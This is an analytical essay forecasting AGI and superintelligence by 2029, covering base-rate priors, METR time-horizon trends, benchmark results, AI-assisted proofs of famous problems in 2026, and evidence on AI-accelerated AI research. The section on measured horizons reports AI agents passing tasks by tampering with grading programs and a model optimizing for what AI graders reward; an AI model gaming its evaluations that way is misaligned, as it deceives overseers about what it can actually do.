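The revised calculation assumes that a unit of research is worth as much today as it was in 1957. It may be worth less, because the easy discoveries come first and large groups duplicate each other's work. One way to allow for this is to count each doubling of the total effort as equally valuable. The total doubled about 13 times between 1957 and 2026 and will grow by less than half a doubling in the next three years, which is worth about two average past years. This lowers the chance to 0.6%. Which unit is better depends on how research works, and that can't be determined from 70 years without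 a success.

Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) combines several versions into a central estimate of about 8% for AGI by 2036, and other reasonable choices gave between 1% and 18%. The calendar-year version with a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives about 4% for the same period, so much of the 8% comes from growth in research and computing. The report's central estimate for 2100 is 20%. These are probabilities of AGI, so they are upper limits for superintelligence by the same dates.

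### How far evidence can move the starting point

The Riemann hypothesis shows both the value and the limits of a low base rate. By the end of 2025 it had gone unproved for 166 years, and Laplace's rule gave a 1 in 168 chance, or 0.6%, that somebody would prove it in 2026. Somebody proved it that year, but the rule was not at fault, since it would have been right about nearly every other year and nearly every other famous open problem. Still, anyone who knew what Anthropic's model could do that autumn should have abandoned the 0.6% estimate.

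Suppose a set of test results is 20 times as likely to appear if AGI will exist by 2029 as if it won't. Seeing those results multiplies the odds by 20, which raises a starting probability of 0.8% to 14% and one of 6% to about 55%. Strong evidence can therefore turn a remote possibility into a serious one, but whether the final probability is well below one half or slightly above it still depends on the starting probability.

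A starting probability of about 1% to 6% for AGI by the end of 2029 seems reasonable, with a lower one for superintelligence. The upper end already accounts for the rapid growth of research, so that growth is not a reason to raise the probability further. Direct measurements of what AI systems can do are separate evidence, because the only thing the model takes into account about AI's progress is that nobody has succeeded yet, and its estimate would be the same if AI had made no progress since 1956.

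## What measured trends in AI performance say about 2029

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the measure of AI progress that forecasters cite most often. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, so a single trend line can cover every leading model since 2019.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR asks skilled people to do a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and records how long each one takes. The original set ranged from steps that take a programmer between 1 and 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve gives the chance *p* that the model succeeds at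 a task that takes a person *t* hours:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. The number *b* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may take minutes to do a task that would take a person 12 hours.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the figure at 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a warning that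 the tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

METR has since built a harder set of tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents the first results. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can do is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). But METR mostly estimated the human times for the new tasks instead of measuring them, so the evidence for the latest part of the trend is weaker than for the earlier part.

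### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Developers choose different benchmarks and some are much harder than others, so a plain average would mean little. Epoch AI instead estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each benchmark. It picks the values that best reproduce all the known scores under the rule

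expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Examiners use similar methods to compare students who took different exams. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high *C* even if nobody tested it on easy ones.

The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since September 2024 it has grown by about 14 points a year. At that rate it would reach about 212 by the end of 2029, a slightly larger gain than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. That would be a great deal of progress, but no score on the index corresponds to superintelligence.

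In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam writes that among the models METR had tested, a gain of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the time horizon at 80% reliability. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's own figures. This is not independent confirmation, because the conversion comes from METR's data.

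### Extending the trend to December 2029

There are 43 months between May 2026 and December 2029. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every *d* months, it ends at

16 × 2^(43 ÷ d) hours.

The table uses three doubling times and counts 2,000 hours as a year's work.

| Doubling time | Origin of the rate | Doublings | 50% horizon in December 2029 | As working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend from 2019 | 6.1 | About 1,100 hours | 7 months |
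| 4 months | Several readings in 2026 | 10.8 | About 27,500 hours | 14 years |
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 figure for models since 2024 | 14.7 | About 426,000 hours | Over 200 years |

The last result is nearly 400 times the first, although all three rates come from the same kind of data. Starting instead from a 40-hour week in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months gives about 50,000 hours, or 25 years of work.

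Changing the tasks can affect the results as much as changing the models. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. At 109 days, the horizon in December 2029 would be about 65,500 hours. The revision alone makes the forecast more than six times as long.

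Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models made the easier gain between GPT-4 and o1, which probably makes growth in those years look faster than the underlying improvement. Above 30 minutes, Fithian found that difficulty does rise almost steadily with the logarithm of human time, so his result gives no reason to expect a slowdown at the task lengths that matter now.

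The longest horizons in the table are also hard to interpret. Almost nobody spends 14 years on one task. Work of that size is usually done by a team, say seven people for two years, and involves coordination and changes of plan, both of which are mostly absent from METR's tasks.

### From a long horizon to a reliable one

An AI that fails half the time is a poor candidate for superintelligence. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours for 50% reliability and 4 hours for 80%. That ratio of four means that *b* is 1 in METR's formula, so the 90% horizon is a ninth of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is one ninety-ninth. On this curve, Claude Mythos Preview would be at least 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than ten minutes.

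The any-human test set out earlier requires the AI to win 90% of contests against specialists who have up to a month, or about 170 working hours. If task length were the only obstacle, the AI would need a 50% horizon of about 9 × 170 = 1,530 hours. Models would reach that at the end of 2027 if the horizon doubled every 89 days, in the summer of 2028 if it doubled every four months, and in early 2030 if it doubled every seven months. So even the 90% requirement does not rule out passing the test by 2029, provided that the faster trends continue and that success on METR's tasks is equivalent to winning the test's contests.

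It probably means less, because METR counts a task as done when the work meets a set standard, whereas the test asks whether the work is better than a leading specialist's. The reliability figures are also less certain than they look. METR (2026) points out that the curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. Improving on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower a model's 80% horizon. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. It expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend, though.

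Few long tasks are available for measuring AI performance. Most tasks behind the original trend took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for leading models at the time, many of them hacking puzzles or machine-learning exercises of the kind developers train for. One or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range spans about 15 months of progress.

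Measured horizons also depend on how evaluators score cheating, because AI agents sometimes pass a task by, for instance, tampering with the program that marks it. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if the evaluators discard the runs with cheating. The first rule puts the 50% horizon below the length of these tasks, and the other two put it above. This problem could grow, since newer models have learned what automatic graders reward. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, optimizes for whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

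### Clean tasks and real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have results that software can check. Lee contrasts them with workplace tasks, which depend on other people and have goals that can change midway. METR itself found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work than when an automatic test grades it.

Naam used newer data from inside OpenAI and Google to compare how AI performs on benchmarks and on tasks that the companies' own staff give it. On the staff's tasks, models are 80% reliable up to a task length of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

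Part of the gap may come from how people measure time. METR measures how long tasks take a generally skilled programmer, but somebody who knows the particular code can be up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures reflect that faster speed, the unexplained gap shrinks to a factor of three or four. The companies' numbers may also be growing slowly because staff give models vaguer and harder jobs of the same length as the models improve. Neither explanation supports the claim that today's AI can do a week of ordinary research work unaided.

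If the 16-minute figure from October 2026 doubled every four months, it would reach about 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks, by December 2029. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach only 11.5 hours. Naam argues that the real-work horizon is growing more slowly than the benchmark trend. Faisal reports Naam's estimate that the gap between the real-work horizon and the AI Futures Project's original *AI 2027* scenario has roughly tripled since June.

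METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Faisal reports that the design by Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too few tasks of this kind to calculate a growth rate, so the trend is least certain where models would have to improve most to reach superintelligence.

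### Two benchmarks that models conquered

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But corrections to the answers can explain at most a small part of the rise.

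ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to be harder to train for. It consists of unfamiliar interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gives the following scores in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026).

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
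| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with the foundation's standard software | 62.7% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with memory-management features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

The last two rows come from the same model on the same day. Changing the software around it took it from failing more than a third of the test to passing nearly all of it. The 0.5% score in March was not proof that language models cannot adapt to new situations, as results within six months showed. Yet the foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and METR's judgement tasks are one reason to agree.

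Reviews of the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, are similarly mixed. Mowshowitz finds that it solves extremely hard problems and then misunderstands what the user wanted. High scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 therefore resolve some specific doubts about AI, but they do not establish whether it is generally competent.

### The mathematics of late 2026

The year's most impressive results were on previously unsolved problems rather than benchmarks. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved a fairly well-known question of Paul Erdős about distances between points. By September, models were working on much more famous problems.

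#### Navier–Stokes and OpenAI's manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years building such breakdowns, or "blow-ups", using an external force. In September, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University extended their work to several related equations (Tao 2026, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*).

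*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that on 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Its agents had found a blow-up in a fluid with a force acting on it. The official problem allows such a force, but a blow-up without one is a stronger result. The agents were working in a field where people had already made progress. In a dispute over credit, Buckmaster alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*).

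On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Many came with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI cautioned that the others could contain errors. One result was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime.

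#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on a single line. The function's values depend on the prime numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any given point stays as close as possible to the formula that predicts it.

Alpöge worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. He released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The next day the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified that the proof is correct.

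The organisations first confirmed that the final theorem matches Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. They then ran several independent checking programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument (Mint, 2026). The programs worked on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately compiled every file and found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and does not assume its own conclusion (Head Topics, *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors (Techno-Science, 2026).

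The organisations' certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a generalised version, which applies to a wider family of functions, and Sutherland's checks included statements of that kind.

Alpöge's description of the work shows roughly what he and Claude each contributed. The argument builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method needs an operation like differentiation, which whole numbers do not have. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a toy version of the problem, and he steered the search to the corresponding situation for whole numbers. There, he and Claude replaced Stepanov's operation with a long chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and supplied many of the later steps. Alpöge admits that his summary of those steps "might make zero sense". So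 Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude then did mathematics that he could not have done alone.

As of December 2026, no journal had published a complete account that people can read, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether Alpöge can receive one of its prizes. Its rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, and its president says they date from "a pre-AI era". The proof's size may be a smaller obstacle than it first seemed. Alpöge has apologised for a joke about the 250,000 pages that newspapers quoted, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean code to 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

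#### The fluid results of 20 November

Alpöge and Buckmaster released two other proofs that day. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks all three by how well people understand them. The best understood shows that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up without any external force. It has both a readable version and a Lean version. The second-best understood does the same for Navier–Stokes. Tao writes that its strategy is clear, since it starts from an approximate solution found by computer and then proves that an exact one lies nearby. But the paper still needs proper writing up. The Riemann proof is the least understood of the three.

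The Navier–Stokes proof has also had less checking than the Riemann proof. Soon after its release, a numerical certificate it depends on was still to come, according to its files, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked the proof.

### Whether mathematics predicts other fields

People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, as Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Its proof therefore avoids a fair worry about earlier AI proofs, that companies picked whichever famous problems turned out to be easy for machines. Armstrong and Sotala also used the hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs insight instead of steady work. In March 2026 Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize it partly because a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection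 between two areas. A person supplied part of that insight, but by his own account not most of it. This weakens the argument that AI will stall because it cannot have new ideas.

Mathematics might still be a poor guide to progress in other fields, because proofs can be checked automatically. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a quick, reliable way to judge each attempt. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can judge as many attempts as needed. A model can also produce thousands of bad arguments on the way to a proof, because Lean rejects them. No similar checker exists for peace negotiations or novels, and it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

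Buckmaster called OpenAI's September announcement "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison is also a reason for caution, since Deep Blue could only play chess. Claude and GPT-6 Astra, however, also write software, summarise contracts and answer medical questions. Each uses a single model for all these tasks, so some transfer between skills is likely, but results on METR's judgement tasks suggest that the transfer is far from complete.

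The fields most likely to follow mathematics are those where a computer or a cheap experiment can check whether an answer works, such as programming and parts of chip design. Codebreaking is another, and there are signs of progress there. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, American security agencies and eight technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, issued statements in early December about recent advances in cryptography and urged a rapid change of encryption methods, though the details are unclear. Some AI research also has measurable results, so the effects could spread beyond these fields. But a system that excelled only at checkable work would not meet the resolution criteria used here, which also require success in negotiation, fiction and everyday practical reasoning.

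### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Yann LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that they learn too little about the physical world from text, and that their mistakes accumulate because they produce answers piece by piece. By the second argument, if each step goes wrong with probability *e* and nobody corrects it, the chance of completing *n* steps correctly is (1 − e)ⁿ. That chance falls to one half after about 0.69 ÷ e steps, or 69 steps at an error rate of 1%.

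This objection weakens as error rates fall. Under the same formula, cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the number to about 690, so a steady fall in errors produces exponential growth in the length of tasks. The formula also ignores agents' ability to notice and repair mistakes. The growth in measured horizons is consistent with falling error rates, self-correction, or both. LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to answer, but Musk's "anything digital" claim and the any-human test both leave out physical work.

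The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his series on AI and computing on the Effective Altruism Forum. Rising computing costs are central to this kind of argument, and *METR Time Horizons* describes one way they could slow progress. Horizons grew about tenfold a year after 2024, compared with threefold before, because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training budget, the company can multiply that spending by 50 while raising the total by only half. A second fiftyfold increase would multiply the total by more than 17. Growth should therefore slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, which *METR Time Horizons* expected in 2026 or 2027.

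By November 2026 this had not happened on METR's measure. A doubling every 3.6 months is again tenfold growth a year. That does not refute the mechanism, because a budget can only be restructured once and 2027 has not started yet.

Money and electricity also limit how fast AI computing can grow. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Three more years of growth at that rate would bring their annual spending to about $4 trillion in 2029, roughly the size of the British economy. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest operating site at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. If that maximum doubled every year, the largest site would need about nine such reactors by the end of 2029. Companies can get part of the way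 to these figures by 2029, but probably not all the way.

AI would keep improving if spending stopped growing, but more slowly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows roughly elevenfold a year, with investment contributing a factor of 2.5. Without that factor, better chips and algorithms would still increase effective computing power about 4.5 times a year. If horizons depend on the number of times effective computing power doubles, a horizon doubling time of four months would lengthen to about 6.4 months. If spending stopped growing at the start of 2028, the 50% horizon would reach about 6,100 hours in December 2029, or three years of work, instead of 14 years. Even this estimate could be high, because algorithms might also improve more slowly with fewer new chips for experiments. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined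 Anthropic's internal data and found no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next year, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

### Evidence from research and the economy

METR has also compared AI with people on an open-ended problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, the volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% improvement costs people about $2,500, mostly for ideas that fail. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per run. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, and two older models made no improvement that could be verified. AI was cheaper than people only on budgets below a threshold that varied by model and was at most about $3,300. Spending more on the models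 did not produce results the way hiring people did, though these are mid-2026 models and their successors may already do better.

Individual users report much larger gains. Mowshowitz reports that Eli Tyre built software in two months, with 70 hours at the screen, and used one of Anthropic's models to estimate how long the work would once have taken. The estimate was at least 7,000 hours. That would be at least a hundredfold saving, but the estimate comes from an AI, and Tyre might never have paid for 7,000 hours of work.

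McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share that saw any effect on profit stayed at 37%. New technology usually takes years to pay off, so these figures are better evidence of how fast firms adapt than of what models can do.

The figures for software are more informative, because programmers adopted AI early and it is unusually good at their work. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads. To turn code into a product people want, somebody still has to decide what to build and whether the result is good enough. Those decisions resemble the tasks on which the models METR tested did worst.

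## How soon superintelligence could follow automated AI research

People at AI companies still choose which experiments to run. Researchers call the skill of choosing well "research taste", and according to Mowshowitz, many forecasters see it as the main thing AI lacks as a researcher. Extending a measured trend to 2029 is a poor way to predict what would happen if AI acquired this skill. AI development could then become much faster than at any time since 2019, and most forecasts of superintelligence before 2030 depend on that speedup.

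### The feedback loop

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI does part of the research that improves AI. It writes the code that trains new models, suggests experiments and interprets the results. This work produces better software, such as an algorithm that needs fewer calculations to train a model to a given level. The company then trains a more capable model on the same chips, or runs more copies of the old one, and uses the new model or the extra copies in the next round of research.

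Researchers often measure the gain in "effective compute" from one model to the next. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines this gain as the factor by which a company would have had to increase its computing power to match the newer model with the older algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed for training, effective compute doubles even if the company adds no chips.

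AI is already helping to improve AI, but people still direct the work. In *2027*, the blogger therandomarchivist recounts that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has since classified GPT-6.2 Astra as having "High" capability for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

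### When progress speeds up and when it slows down

Better AI makes research faster, but the remaining problems get harder as researchers solve the easy ones. The number *r* describes which effect is stronger. It is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, the supply of chips stays fixed, and the amount of research done each month is proportional to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, but the AI now does research twice as fast. So each doubling takes

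2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.6 months | 14 months | Just over 6 years |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 2.5 years |
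| 1.2 | 2.7 months | 1.1 months | 19 months |
| 2 | 2.1 months | 4 days | 10 months |

At an *r* of 1.2, the model implies infinitely many doublings in less than 28 months. That is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall as software approaches the limits of what the chips can do. The model is more useful for the early stages, where whether *r* is above 1 matters less than people often suggest. The first four doublings take 10 months at an *r* of 1.2 and 16 months at 0.8. Over a year or two, the loop's initial speed can matter as much as whether it accelerates.

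### Estimates of r and the supply of computing power

Nobody has measured *r* for AI that does its own research, so the estimates come from past research by people. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and found higher values in some other fields. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a central estimate of 1.2 for AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This range is too wide to settle whether progress would speed up.

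The main dispute is about experiments. An AI company can copy its AI researchers cheaply, but they all need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

With ten times the labour and the same computing power, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. Scarce chips would slow the loop without stopping it, but they would also raise the threshold. If labour counts only to the power of 0.55 and the supply of chips is fixed, *r* has to exceed 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to accelerate. (Some estimates of *r* already allow for scarce computing power, and applying the correction to those would count it twice.)

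Other formulas give very different results. If testing each idea takes a fixed amount of computing power, a million extra researchers would not speed up progress once the chips are fully in use. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from AI companies to estimate how easily labour could replace computing power. They found that it could do so readily under one set of assumptions, but not at all under another, in which experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

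AI could also make better use of chips by choosing more promising experiments or testing ideas on smaller models. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects something like this. He compares machine learning with mathematics, where AI advanced very quickly in the autumn of 2026. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he considers machine learning "messier" and more dependent on computing power, but thinks it could see similar gains. His comparison has the same weakness as Wang's, because running an experiment takes far more computing power than checking a proof.

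### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

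METR wanted to know whether progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything would stop it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power used in training, staff numbers, surveys, the volume of code teams produced, and documents about research AI had done autonomously. METR also interviewed about 15 people. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

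In the main measurement, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish, and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

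The 1.9 figure depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The result also depends on the starting period, and METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

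Unreleased models also account for part of the result. Infobae reports that Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR got a higher figure because it added newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the released models could explain the data as a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth at the old rate.

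The evidence for a doubling comes from one company, and public data do not show a similar one across the industry. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best score on Epoch AI's index grew only slightly faster than its average rate since September 2024. This may be because the best public models lag behind what the companies use internally, or because Anthropic has accelerated more than its competitors.

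Outsiders also cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though their agreement allowed METR to disclose the removal. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. His argument is reasonable, but without the evidence readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own staff disagreed on some points.

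### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

AI progress can speed up without automated AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. An advance of this kind speeds up progress for a while but does not cause further acceleration.

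METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guesses that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the overall pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of that increase would mean that AI alone raised it to about 1.7 times.

This helps reconcile METR's result with Anthropic's earlier statements. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, Benzinga (2026) reports. Anthropic had become less confident of this because its tests no longer captured improvement. In its September report on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Both statements are compatible with a figure of 1.7.

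METR nevertheless criticised the August report, saying the public version "overall understates" the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

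Tadepalli disputes the 80%. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. These chips are separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as a cause. In his model, doubling both labour and research computing doubles the pace. Doubling labour alone would have multiplied it by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so AI's share of the acceleration would be under half. However, he infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, and METR saw internal records that he did not.

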